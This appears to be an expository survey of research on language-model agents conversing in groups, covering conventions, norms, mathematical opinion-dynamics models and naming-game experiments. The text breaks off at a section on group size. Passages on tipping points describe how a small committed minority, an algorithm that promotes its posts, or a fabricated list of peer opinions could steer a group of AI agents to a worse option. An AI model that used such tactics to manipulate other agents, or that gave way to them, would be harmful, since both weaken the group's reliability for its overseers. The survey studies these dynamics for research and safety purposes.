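# What conversations between AI systems show about cooperation, convergence and shared values

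## What is studied when AI systems talk to each other

In a conversation between AI systems, the output of one language model becomes part of the input of another model, or of a second copy of the same one. Developers build such exchanges into teams of programs that write software, do research or debate an answer. Social scientists use groups of conversing models as artificial populations. For decades, they simulated people with agents that followed hand-coded rules and traded abstract signals. Agents built on language models argue, gossip and negotiate in ordinary language, and they draw on much of what people have written about human behavior. This makes the simulations richer but the results harder to interpret. Researchers study when conversation leads a group of these agents to cooperate and when it leads them only to agree. Their work is also relevant to AI safety, where one question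 is whether a group of systems, taken as a whole, acts on the values its makers intended.

### From a prompt to a conversation

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is; at zero, the program always picks the most likely token. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), represents this process as a function, f(p) → a, from a prompt p to an answer a. The function keeps nothing between calls, so if a second question depends on the first, the new prompt has to include the first question and its answer.

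Ordinary software called a harness assembles each prompt, sends it to the model and saves the reply. An agent is a language model that a harness runs over several steps, with its own instructions and record of past events.

Suppose two agents, A and B, run on copies of one model and have to agree on a name for a shared folder. The harness sends a prompt that holds only A's instructions, and the model returns a proposal, "results". The harness saves this in A's record as A's own words and in B's record as a message from a partner. It then calls the model with B's instructions followed by the proposal. Because the prompt now contains "results", a reply that uses the word is much more likely, and the model returns an acceptance with a request to add the month. The third prompt holds A's instructions, A's proposal and B's request, and the reply is "results-december", a name neither agent was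 instructed to use. Every later prompt for either agent contains this name, which makes any other name unlikely.

A model receives another agent's message only as text in its prompt, alongside its instructions and any other content, and only a label marks whose words they are. Experimenters can exploit this, as Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) did in *LLMs Trust Their Own* when they put seven identical wrong answers into a model's prompt and labelled them as other participants' answers. A conversation between copies of one model is called self-play, and a conversation between different models is called mixed-play.

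### What a conversation changes

A conversation between AI systems changes the text in each agent's prompt, called its context, and any notes that the software running the agents stores for later prompts. It doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model turns prompts into replies. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) ran eight copies of one model through 30 rounds of talk. In each round, the agents paired off for four conversations of six turns each. After every round, the software extracted notes from the conversations and carried them into the next. By the end, the eight agents had different histories but still ran on the same weights.

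A group's agreements are therefore stored in its records, and a new copy of the model started without those records has no access to the agreements. A prompt can hold only so much text, so during a long run the harness has to drop or compress the older parts of the records. A remark left out of the summary no longer has any direct effect.

The separation no longer holds when developers train on the transcripts. Human-written text is limited, and van Duijn and colleagues describe efforts to generate new training data from simulations with many agents and to fine-tune models on it (that is, train existing models further). A habit that began as a few lines in one group's context could then enter the weights and appear in agents that never had contact with the original group.

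### Conventions, norms and values

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two diners want to meet and can go to either Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same restaurant, whichever it is, and 0 if they don't. This is a coordination problem in which the diners' interests coincide and they only need to match each other's choice. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis defined a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, one that lasts because nobody has reason to leave it while the others stay. Driving on the right is a standard example. Lewis required that everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and would have preferred to follow some incompatible rule if the others had followed it. All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

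*Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account of convention as arguably still the received view, and argues that even a single person can have conventions by coordinating with past and future selves. If so, a stable habit in one agent with a memory is not evidence of coordination within a group.

Common knowledge is a demanding requirement for a language model, and perhaps for people too. Tyler Burge objected in 1975 that an isolated society that believes its language is the only possible one still speaks by convention. He located the arbitrariness in the situation and its history, so the members need not know of any alternative. His account suits research on AI agents better because researchers can apply it without first deciding what a model knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Cailin O'Connor's proposal to treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree,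 depending on how likely an outcome was to emerge. If a model picks one of two words 95 times in 100 when asked alone, agreement on that word among a group of its copies is a convention only in a weak sense.

Cooperation raises a different problem, because an individual can gain by defecting. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri uses, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector earns 4 and leaves the other player with nothing. Each player therefore earns one more by defecting, whatever the other does. In a coordination game an agent has no motive to choose differently from its partner, so, as van Duijn and colleagues point out, a failure there is a failure of ability. But a defection in the prisoner's dilemma may come from inability or from a calculation of individual gain, and the score alone doesn't show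 which.

In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri argues that social norms address situations where people's interests conflict but everyone could still gain by acting together. According to the book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies, and prefer to follow it provided they hold two expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough other people follow the rule. The normative expectation is that enough other people think one ought to follow it, and may be ready to reward or punish.

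"Ought" has a strong sense in this definition. People ought to drive on the right because they risk their lives otherwise, which is mere prudence. Someone who cuts a cake ought to cut equal slices because that is fair. The follower of an equal-division norm may cut equal slices even when a bigger one is there for the taking, but would lose the wish to do so on learning that nobody else follows the rule or expects it. The chapter works out what this conditional preference does to the prisoner's dilemma:

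| Outcome | Payoff to self | Rank for a narrowly self-interested player | Rank for a norm follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 2nd | 1st |
| Self defects, other cooperates | 4 | 1st | 3rd |
| Both defect | 1 | 3rd | 2nd |
| Self cooperates, other defects | 0 | 4th | 4th |

A self-interested player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. A norm follower does best by matching the other player's choice, so two norm followers face a coordination game with a good solution, in which both cooperate, and a bad one, in which both defect. The outcome then depends on what each expects the other to do, and talking can change those expectations even when it doesn't change the payoffs.

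A norm can exist without anyone visibly obeying it, so a record of behaviour is poor evidence by itself. The Ik, starving hunter-gatherers whom Colin Turnbull described in 1972, mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and be owed a favour. Bicchieri's account of norms allows beliefs and preferences to be dispositions, which show when circumstances change. This suggests a test that also works for machines. An experimenter can tell an agent that the others have stopped following the rule, or no longer mind if it is broken, and see whether its behaviour changes.

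Values apply more broadly than conventions or norms. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) describes them as standards that hold across actions and situations, that people rank by importance, and that guide choices when values conflict. Someone who ranks benevolence above achievement will help a struggling colleague even if it means missing a deadline, and will do something similar at home. Schwartz also ties values to feeling, but that is a claim about people, and we can set it aside and still ask whether an agent applies the same standard in different situations and keeps to it when that means giving something up. A single conversation in which two agents praise honesty is very little evidence of that.

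Bicchieri (2014) observes in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that moral norms, unlike social ones, bind people whatever others do. "Nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for unpaid dues, but "my fellow soldiers all did it" does not excuse an atrocity. This difference matters for safety because an AI system that keeps to a standard only while its neighbours do will drop it when the group stops following it.

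### What the experimenter decides

Much of what a study can show depends on choices the experimenter makes before the first message. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the group's organisation, means of communication, diversity and size, and describes each agent by its model, memory, tools and role.

Researchers first choose between copies of one model and a mix of models. With copies, any difference between agents must come from their instructions, their histories or chance. A mixed group gives a better idea of whether a result holds generally, but makes it harder to separate the effects of conversation from differences in training. Groups range from two agents to the million that one social-media simulator supports.

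Studies also vary what each agent sees. Zheng and colleagues split eight agents into two halves that exchanged no messages, and gave each half a different private brief on the topic under discussion. Soffer and colleagues tested the effect of arbitrary group labels on 12 models. A model abandoned its own answer for that of a wrong majority in 13.3% of trials when nobody had a group label, and in 4.2% when the prompt placed the model in Group Blue and the majority in Group Green.

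An agent's memory may be a full transcript, a set of notes or nothing. Payoffs are points described in the prompt. They bring the model no material gain, so they affect its behavior only as far as training has made it respond to such descriptions. Some studies set no payoffs, and others use very simple ones, as in the naming game, where two agents succeed by producing the same word.

Finally, agents may exchange arguments or only choices. In *SODE* (2026), each agent receives the rules and the history of play and returns a single token, C for cooperate or D for defect, while in other studies agents write paragraphs. A change of mind means something different in the two designs, because an argument can give the other agent a fact it lacked, whereas a choice shows only what an agent chose.

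### Influence or common training

Agents may agree because they influenced one another, or because the same training gave them the same inclinations before they interacted, and the final answers can look identical either way. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a thin line between emergence and retrieval, since a norm that simulated agents converge on may have emerged from their interaction or come ready-made from the human writing in their training data.

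The basic comparison is between the answers agents give after a discussion and the answers the same agents give alone. If a model alone gives answer X nine times in ten, eight copies that never communicate will all answer X in 43% of trials (0.9⁸), so unanimity after a discussion is weak evidence that the copies influenced each other. If the model alone splits evenly between two answers, eight isolated copies will agree in under 1% of trials (2 × 0.5⁸), so regular unanimity after a discussion would suggest that the discussion influenced their answers.

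Observing agents outside controlled experiments rarely shows whether they influenced each other or were already similar. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that agents' posts on Chirper.ai, a social network of language-model agents, moved away from their initial backstories over time, which is consistent with influence. Similarity between connected agents is harder to interpret, because they may have connected because they were already alike.

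Even in the laboratory, agents that never talk may be the wrong baseline for measuring the effect of conversation. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, agents discussed a budget for 30 rounds and then answered an unrelated ten-item personality questionnaire. Their answers had shifted more than those of copies that received the same briefs but never talked, by 0.917 points in one scenario and 0.912 in another. These are sums over five traits, so the effect is about 0.18 points per trait. Another set of copies wrote private reflections instead, using the same number of model calls. Their answers also shifted more than those of the silent copies, by 0.688 and 0.713 points, or about three-quarters of the effect. The remaining difference between talking and solitary writing was positive in both scenarios, but too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance. Much of the apparent social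 influence may therefore come from producing a lot of text.

Once agents have talked, their answers depend on a shared history, so a conversation among eight agents counts as one observation. Researchers therefore need to run more conversations to get enough data. A side test in the same experiment compared three runs with three others, and the smallest p-value its method could return was 0.10, however large the effect.

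Researchers can also try to rule out retrieval by using rules that no model could have met in training. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed a newcomer agent in a simulated community with one of 50 invented rules, which were hidden and arbitrary, such as a rule that queues must zigzag. Any violation, by the newcomer or by one of the scripted residents, drew a visible red X. After 200 steps of learning, the best language model completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes. Models sometimes corrected themselves after being sanctioned but made poor use of the sanctions against others. So a model that appears to have picked up a familiar norm from its companions may well have known it already.

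Comparing a group with an agent working alone also helps check the quality of the group's work. Fan and colleagues propose dividing the group's score by the best score a single agent reaches on the same computing budget, and counting only a ratio above 1 as a gain from collaboration. They warn against treating agreement as success. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures disagreement, where p is the share of agents that give each answer. It is one bit when eight agents split evenly between two answers and zero when all eight give the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

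## Mathematical models of how a group comes to agree

Long before language models existed, physicists, economists and mathematicians studied agreement by reducing a conversation to a rule for how an agent changes after an encounter. They then worked out what happens when everyone in a group follows that rule. These models represent language only as a word, a number, or a choice between two options. They are still useful for research on AI agents because some give numerical predictions of when a group will agree, which experiments can check. They also show how a group can settle on an option that most of its members would not have picked on their own.

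### The naming game

Steels (1995), in *A Self-Organizing Spatial Vocabulary*, described artificial agents that build a common vocabulary by talking to each other. In 2006 Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues cut the idea down to a minimal version in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. Their agents keep no record of how well a word has worked and have no method for picking the best one. There is a single object to name, and every agent starts with an empty list of names. In each game, the program draws two agents at random and makes one the speaker and the other the hearer. They follow three rules:

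1. The speaker says a name drawn at random from its list. If the list is empty, it invents a name.
2. If the hearer's list lacks this name, the game fails and the hearer adds the name.
3. If the hearer's list has the name, the game succeeds and both agents delete every other name they hold.

With four agents, a run might go like this:

| Game | Speaker and hearer | Name | Result | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
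|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | tovi (new) | failure | tovi | tovi | – | – |
| 2 | 3 to 4 | meko (new) | failure | tovi | tovi | meko | meko |
| 3 | 2 to 3 | tovi | failure | tovi | tovi | meko, tovi | meko |
| 4 | 1 to 3 | tovi | success | tovi | tovi | tovi | meko |
| 5 | 3 to 4 | tovi | failure | tovi | tovi | tovi | meko, tovi |
| 6 | 4 to 2 | tovi | success | tovi | tovi | tovi | tovi |

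In game 6, agent 4 could just as easily have said "meko". Agent 2 would then have added it to its list, and the contest would have continued. But once all four lists hold only "tovi", no agent has another name to say, so the agreement is permanent.

A group of any size eventually agrees. From any state, one agent could speak twice to each of the others and say the same name every time, which would take 2(N − 1) games and leave everyone with only that name. This is very unlikely in a large group, but its probability p is above zero. The chance that the group still disagrees after k stretches of 2(N − 1) games is at most (1 − p)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows.

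The proof doesn't show how agreement develops. In simulations, almost nothing seems to happen for a long time, and then the group switches quickly. At first the agents have invented about N/2 different names and each agent knows only a few, so nearly every game fails and the lists grow. If each agent holds k names, a hearer knows the spoken name with a probability of roughly k ÷ (N/2), or 2k/N. Each failure adds one name to the group's lists, and each success deletes about 2k. Gains and losses balance when 2k × 2k/N is about 1, so the lists stop growing when k is on the order of √N.

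By then some names are slightly more common than others. A more common name succeeds more often, and each success removes all other names from two agents' lists. Those agents are then more likely to say it when they next speak, so its lead grows. To calculate the speed of the final switch, Baronchelli and colleagues assume that every agent already has the winning name on its list, so only deletions remain. The build-up takes a number of games proportional to N^1.5, and the switch a number proportional to N^1.25. The switch's share of the run therefore falls as N^−0.25, which makes it a tenth as big in a group 10,000 times larger.

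*In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics* (Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels, 2008) reports a run with 10,000 agents in which the lists were longest after 620,000 games and agreement was complete after 1.3 million. By the 2006 paper's formula for the success rate, 3t/N² after t games, only about 2 games in 100 were succeeding at the halfway point, so an observer would have seen almost no sign of the coming convention. It is less clear whether richer systems behave this way. In an essay that reuses the 2006 paper's title, Baronchelli (2026) notes that recent reports of AI agents adopting shared expressions do not demonstrate the same sharp transition.

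The rules also let any agent meet any other. *The Emergence of Consensus* (Baronchelli, 2017) describes a grid where agents talk only to their neighbours. Each district quickly settles on its own name, and the districts then compete slowly along their borders. In a network of close-knit communities with few links between them, the whole group can take an extremely long time to agree, or never agree.

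### Averaging and copying

Unlike names, numerical estimates can be averaged. In statistician Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, every agent holds a number and in each round replaces it with a weighted average of the numbers it hears and, usually, its own. If x(t) is the list of opinions in round t and M is the table of weights, then x(t + 1) = Mx(t).

Suppose three agents estimate how many days a job will take, starting with 10, 20 and 60. In each round, the first gives half its weight to its own estimate and a quarter to each of the others. The second and third each give half to their own estimate and half to the first agent's. The estimates are 25, 15 and 35 after one round and 25, 20 and 30 after two, and they approach 25 rather than 30, the average of the opening estimates. The first agent's opening estimate makes up half of the final answer because both of the others give half their weight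 to that agent. The other two opening estimates make up a quarter each.

Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, gives the general result that opinions converge to a single value if a chain of listening leads from every agent to every other and the group can't get caught in a cycle. For example, two agents that each fully adopt the other's opinion would swap opinions forever. The final value is a weighted average of the initial opinions, and an agent's weight depends on who listens to it and how influential those listeners are.

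A group can agree on a value that is wrong. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, proved that averaging leads a growing society to the truth if and only if the largest weight that any agent has in the final value shrinks towards zero. They also found that the speed of agreement is unrelated to whether the group reaches the truth. The theorem assumes that the opening opinions are right on average and that their errors are independent. Copies of one language model fit this assumption poorly, because they share their training and so are likely to share mistakes, which averaging cannot remove.

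In DeGroot's model, the weights that agents give each other's opinions come from outside the model and never change, as *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) points out, so an agent that turns out to be unreliable keeps the same influence. The agents also can't trace where an opinion came from, a limitation that *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021) discusses. When the first agent's guess comes back to it through the second and third, it counts the guess again as if it were new information. The estimates in the example move closer together each round even though no agent learns anything about the job, which is a very simple form of the echo effect.

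In the voter model, each agent holds one of two opinions. At each step it picks at random an agent it can see (possibly itself) and copies that agent's opinion instead of averaging. Clifford and Sudbury introduced the model in 1973 to describe animals fighting over territory. A finite, connected group always ends up unanimous, but chance plays a large part in which opinion wins. If everyone can meet everyone and 7 agents in 10 start with opinion A, the group will agree on A with probability 0.7.

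*Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2014) links the copying and averaging models. If opinion A is written as 1 and opinion B as 0, and both models use the same weights, the probability that a copying agent holds A in a given round equals the number that an averaging agent would hold. The probability that copying agents eventually agree on A is therefore the value on which averaging agents would settle. Suppose 1,000 agents start with independent opinions, each with a 0.6 probability of being right. A majority vote on those opinions would almost certainly be right, but if the agents copy each other until they agree, their unanimous opinion will be right only 60% of the time, no better than one agent alone.

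Marking each opinion as strong or weak is enough to fix this problem. In a variant that Mossel and Tamuz describe, every opinion starts out strong. When two strong agents with opposite opinions meet, both keep their opinions but become weak. A strong agent converts a weak opponent, and two weak opponents settle on one opinion at random. Strong opinions therefore cancel in pairs, and the side that began with more of them has some left over to convert everyone else. The agents also trade places at random, so the strong ones move around the network. The group then always ends at the opinion that most agents held at the start.

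The naming game with only two names, A and B, also favours the majority, though its agents know nothing about the group. Suppose an agent that knows only A meets one that knows both names. If the first speaks, it says A and the second drops B. If the second speaks, half the time it says A and drops B, and otherwise it says B, which the first adds to its list. The encounter therefore helps A three times in four. An agent that knows only B needs at least two encounters to switch to A, one to add A to its list and another to drop B, and if it hears B in between, it drops A again. Baronchelli explains that in a large population the bigger faction always wins, and much faster than in the voter model, where agents copy one another. The number of encounters each agent needs grows only with the logarithm of the population size N, while in the voter model it grows with N itself.

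### Following a visible majority

An agent on a message board may be able to see every other agent's opinion. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with language models in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. At each step, their program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents' current opinions, and asks it to choose between two options, A and B. The prompt contains no arguments and no record of the agent's own earlier choice.

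Let m be the group's lean, the number of agents for A minus the number for B, divided by the total. It is +1 if everyone chooses A, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone chooses B, and the share for A is (1 + m)/2. Now suppose that the logarithm of the odds of choosing A rises in a straight line with the lean:

ln[P/(1 − P)] = 2β(m + h)

Solving for P gives the formula that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to their data:

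P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 through zero. β measures conformity. At β = 0 the agent chooses between A and B with equal probability, and at a very high β it follows even a slight majority. The agent is indifferent when m = −h, so the bias h shows how large a majority it takes to cancel the agent's own preference. With h = 0.2, the two balance when 60% of the group favors B. The bias describes an agent that sees a list of other opinions, so it may differ from the preference the same model shows when asked alone.

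To see where the group goes, take the agent that the program has just picked. It held A with probability (1 + m)/2, and after answering it holds A with probability P(m). The average change in the lean is therefore

(1/N){tanh[β(m + h)] − m}

The lean rises when the tanh term is larger than m and falls when it is smaller. The group is in a steady state when m = tanh[β(m + h)]. Physicists use the same equation for a magnet in which the average pull of all the other atoms acts on every atom. For the magnet, β is the inverse of temperature and h is an outside magnetic field.

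Without bias, an even split is always a steady state, but it isn't always stable. Near m = 0, the curve tanh(βm) has slope β. If β is below 1, the curve is flatter than the line y = m and any small lean dies away, but if β is above 1, a small lean grows until most of the group is on one side. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) uses this threshold to explain why some groups of language models coordinate and others don't. For most of the models it covers, β falls once groups are large enough, so models that agree easily in a group of one size may fail to agree in a larger one.

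Now let the agents favour A, with h above zero, and start the group near unanimity for B. It can stay there only if the curve tanh[β(m + h)] meets the line m somewhere on the negative side. A larger h shifts the curve to the left, until at a critical bias h_c it only just touches the line. Where they touch, they must also have the same slope. The slope of the line is 1. The slope of the curve is β(1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]), which at a steady state equals β(1 − m²). Setting this equal to 1 gives m = −s, where

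s = √(1 − 1/β)

Putting m = −s back into the steady-state equation gives −s = tanh[β(h_c − s)]. The inverse function, artanh, undoes the tanh and leaves

h_c = s − artanh(s)/β

The group can stay stuck on an option it is biased against only when β is above 1 and h is smaller than h_c.

Take β = 2. Then s is 0.707 and artanh(s) is 0.881, so h_c = 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. The steady states for a bias below this limit and a bias above it are:

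| Bias h | Lean m | Share for A | Share for B | Kind of state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.98 | 99% | 1% | stable |
| 0.2 | −0.43 | 28.5% | 71.5% | unstable |
| 0.2 | −0.87 | 6% | 94% | stable |
| 0.4 | +0.99 | 99.6% | 0.4% | stable |

With h = 0.2, an agent that sees an evenly split group chooses A 69% of the time. Yet if more than about 71.5% of the group starts at B, the group tends to drift to 94% for B and stay there. If fewer do, it drifts to near unanimity for A. With h = 0.4 there is no such threshold, and even a group that starts unanimously at B ends up at A.

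A finite group can still escape by chance. In a stuck group of 50 agents, about 3 choose A at any one time, and roughly 15 would have to choose it at once for the group to escape. This becomes less likely as the group grows.

De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck state collective misalignment. "Misalignment" here means only that the state conflicts with the agents' own bias, so the group is better off stuck if that bias is towards a bad option.

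### How a minority tips a group

The same equation shows what happens when some members keep to one option whatever the others do. Let there be z such committed agents for every ordinary one. The ordinary agents can't tell them apart and respond to the lean of the whole list,

m_tot = (m + zσ)/(1 + z)

where m is now the lean of the ordinary agents alone and σ is +1 if the minority is committed to A and −1 if it is committed to B. Their steady states solve m = tanh[β(m_tot + h)].

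With β = 2 and h = 0.2 as before, suppose 40 agents committed to B join 100 ordinary agents, 99 of whom choose A. The list now shows 99 for A and 41 for B, and an ordinary agent's chance of choosing A drops from 99% to 92%. Each agent that switches adds to the count for B, which lowers the chance again for the next agent. With fewer committed agents, the switching stops at a new steady state in which most ordinary agents still choose A. As the committed minority grows, this state moves towards the unstable point, and at about 40 committed agents the two merge and vanish. Switching then continues until about 95% of the ordinary agents choose B. Just before this tipping point, 77% of them still choose A, so the majority would look stable in a survey.

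If the committed agents then leave, the ordinary agents continue to favour B. Their lean is well past the unstable point at −0.43, so they settle at 94% for B. No agent remembers the minority, but each one sees a list full of B and tends to answer B. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis, and it also explains why a magnet stays magnetised after the outside field is gone. Returning the group to A is much easier because the bias favours A. About 4 agents committed to A for every 100 ordinary ones would be enough, while without any bias it would take about 19 in either direction. With h = 0.4, a large enough minority could still push the group to B, but the group would return to A after the minority left.

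An attacker may not need that many agents. De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents respond to the opinions they observe, so a small minority that posts more than its share, or that an algorithm promotes, can have the effect of a larger one. An attacker could also show a single agent a made-up list of peers.

Tipping works a little differently in the naming game. Suppose everyone uses B except a minority committed to A. An ordinary agent that hears A adds it to its list, but it will probably meet a B speaker before it hears A again, and that successful exchange deletes A from the list. According to Baronchelli, agents convert to A faster than these exchanges delete it once the minority makes up about 10% of the population. Zhang (2013), in *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks*, traces this threshold to the same kind of merger between a stable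 and an unstable point, and finds that it shifts in sparse networks. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, found that above the threshold the time the group takes to convert grows with the logarithm of its size, while below it the time grows exponentially, so a large group in effect never converts.

The averaging and copying rules have no such threshold. In a connected group of any size, a single agent that never changes its opinion eventually brings all the others to that opinion, because they keep changing theirs. How large a minority has to be to be dangerous therefore depends on which rule the agents follow.

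In the worked example, changing h from 0 to 0.2 moved the requirement from 19 committed agents per 100 to either 40 or 4, which is one reason to doubt any general figure for the critical minority. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) cites results from 3.5% to 40%. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) cites 25% from controlled experiments with people and as little as 0.3% from observations outside the laboratory.

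### What the models leave out

Mossel and Tamuz think that models of opinion exchange have very limited implications for real life and serve at most as allegories. The majority-following model is more informative than that when applied to AI agents, because researchers can measure P(m) directly by showing a language model lists with different majorities. However, the measured curve holds for the model, question and prompt tested, and a conversation in which agents write paragraphs to each other is a very different prompt from a list of names and opinions.

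The worked example also assumes that every agent sees all the others, and the outcome can depend heavily on who sees whom. When β is very high and there is no bias, agents adopt the majority opinion among those they can see. Mossel and Tamuz describe arbitrarily large networks in which 18 well-placed agents that share an opinion can lead all the others to adopt it under this rule. If every agent saw the full list, 18 agents among a million would have no noticeable effect. The agents in the example also have no memory or reputation, and they choose between only two options.

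The most serious omission is the content of the messages. Suppose 49 agents believe that a program is free of bugs, and one has run it and seen it crash. In the majority-following model, the agent with the evidence counts as one opinion in 50. In a real conversation, it could paste in the error message, and the other 49 might rightly change their minds at once. They might also ignore it, or be swayed by a fluent argument for something false. None of these outcomes depends on how many agents hold each view. To represent them, the modeller would have to change h mid-run, and the equations don't determine by how much.

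For the same reason, the final lean can't show whether a group was persuaded or merely outnumbered. Good evidence and 40 stubborn agents can each move a group from A to B and leave it in the same state. The model predicts what agents would do if they considered only how many others held each view. Experimenters can compare this prediction with what agents do when they see the same tally along with the reasons behind it.

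## Laboratory games in which agents settle on a shared word

In the experiments closest to these mathematical models, two agents each choose a word from a short list, score points if they chose the same one, and then see each other's choice. They give no reasons, so any agreement must come from how each model responds to the record of past choices, not from persuasion. Researchers can measure that response directly.

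### Twenty-four copies and ten letters

Later studies build on a version that Ashery and colleagues published in 2025. Their groups usually had 24 copies of one model. In each game, the program picks two copies at random and asks each to choose one of ten letters, listed in a new random order each time. Each agent gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt contains its score and a record of its last five games, including both players' choices.

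In their prompt, Ashery and colleagues describe a 100-round game between Player 1 and Player 2 and don't mention a group, so the model has no information that its partner keeps changing. They ask it to choose a letter for Player 1 and then give a reason, but the partner never receives the reason, and their six-token cap on replies leaves little room for one. Agents with no information about a population can hardly have the expectations about its members that Lewis's definition of a convention requires, so Burge's looser account fits the result better.

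Groups settled on a single letter with each of the four models tested: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 2, 3 and 3.1. All but the Llama 2 groups agreed by population round 15. If a population round is as many games as there are agents, as in the team's later work, those groups needed at most 360 games, or about 30 per agent. Early games mostly failed. Several letters stayed about equally common for a while, and then one quickly took over, much as in the naming game. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed, in about as many rounds as small groups, and so did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

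*The spontaneous emergence of conventions* (Centola and Baronchelli, 2015) had already reported an experiment in cultural evolution in which people played a similar game. A participant and a partner each named a pictured human face, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *The name game* (2015). They earned money if the names matched and paid a penalty if they didn't. The Durango Herald describes rapid, spontaneous agreement among almost 100 people.

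The people had a harder task at the start because they had to think of a name. Two agents choosing from ten letters will match by luck in about one first game in ten, while two strangers naming a face will rarely match. Memory also differed. The Daily Pennsylvanian reports the researchers' theory that people "destroyed" their memory after a penalty. In the naming game, an agent instead clears its list after a success, and the language-model agents remember their last five games regardless of the outcome. Agreement does not seem to depend much on these differences.

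It is less clear whether groups of people would settle on the same kinds of words as groups of models. Ashery and colleagues found that their groups of models favoured particular letters, and they call for tests of whether human groups do too. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied groups that mixed people and AI agents. It found that people were less willing to adopt wording from a partner they took to be an AI, but that this reluctance weakened when AI agents made up a large share of the group.

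### Favourites that a first choice doesn't reveal

If all the letters are equally good, each should win equally often. With the full alphabet, groups of Llama 3 agents always settled on A, which is unsurprising because a single agent with an empty record nearly always picks A. Games with only two letters, Q and M, gave more surprising results. The table's second column gives the share of single agents that chose M before they had played any games. The last two columns give the number of committed agents needed to overturn a unanimous group.

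| Model | First choices for M | Groups settling on M, of 40 | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

None of the first choices differed significantly from an even split, yet all 80 groups of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 settled on M. The evidence for Claude is weaker than Ashery and colleagues suggest, because chance alone would produce a split at least as lopsided as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

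The imbalance comes from how the model responds to its record. After a match, a Llama 3.1 agent repeats its letter more than 99% of the time, and after a mismatch it switches to its partner's letter 97% of the time. These responses are nearly the same for both letters, but they differ more when the record is longer. An agent that said Q and heard M in its first game, then said M and heard Q in its second, picks M 55% of the time in its third. With the letters swapped, a model that treated them alike would pick Q 55% of the time, but Llama 3.1 picks M 85% of the time. Across all the likely records, M's share is 51% in the first game, 49% in the second and 56% in the third. From then on, agents meet M more often, match on it more often and so repeat it more often.

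A version of Llama 3.1 without the additional training that turns a model into an assistant also developed a preference for one word by the second game, so that training is not necessary for the effect.

A single model's answers already lean towards M when its record is not empty, so a researcher could find the lean by testing those records one by one, without running a group. Ashery and colleagues conclude that collective bias is hard to deduce from agents in isolation. That is true of agents with an empty record, but many other prompts also occur in the game.

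### The minority needed to change a word

After the human experiment, Centola wanted to know how small a committed minority could be and still change a norm, according to *Team shows how 'spontaneous' social norms emerge* (2015). To test this with language models, Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's record with successful games on one letter, then introduced agents that always said the other letter.

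The share of committed agents needed to change a group's word ranged from zero to two-thirds. A Llama 3 group of 48 needed only one committed agent to switch from Q to M, but six to switch from M to Q. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents, even though every agent's record contained only successful games with Q. Llama 2 groups of 24 needed 16 committed agents to abandon M. Except for Claude, whose figures were equal in both directions, the results fit tipping theory's prediction that groups of biased agents need fewer committed agents to switch towards the option they favour than away from it.

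Claude's 5 in 24, or 21%, is close to the 25% that experiments with people support, but this may well be a coincidence because the other models' figures vary so much. The figures are also rough. For every model but Llama 3, a change counted only if it happened within 30 population rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. The Llama 3 groups were twice as large as the others, their agents remembered three games instead of five, and their figures come from three runs per condition.

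### From two agents to ten thousand

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how these results change with group size. Live experiments with large groups are very expensive because every choice requires a call to the model, so they measured the model's response to every possible record in advance.

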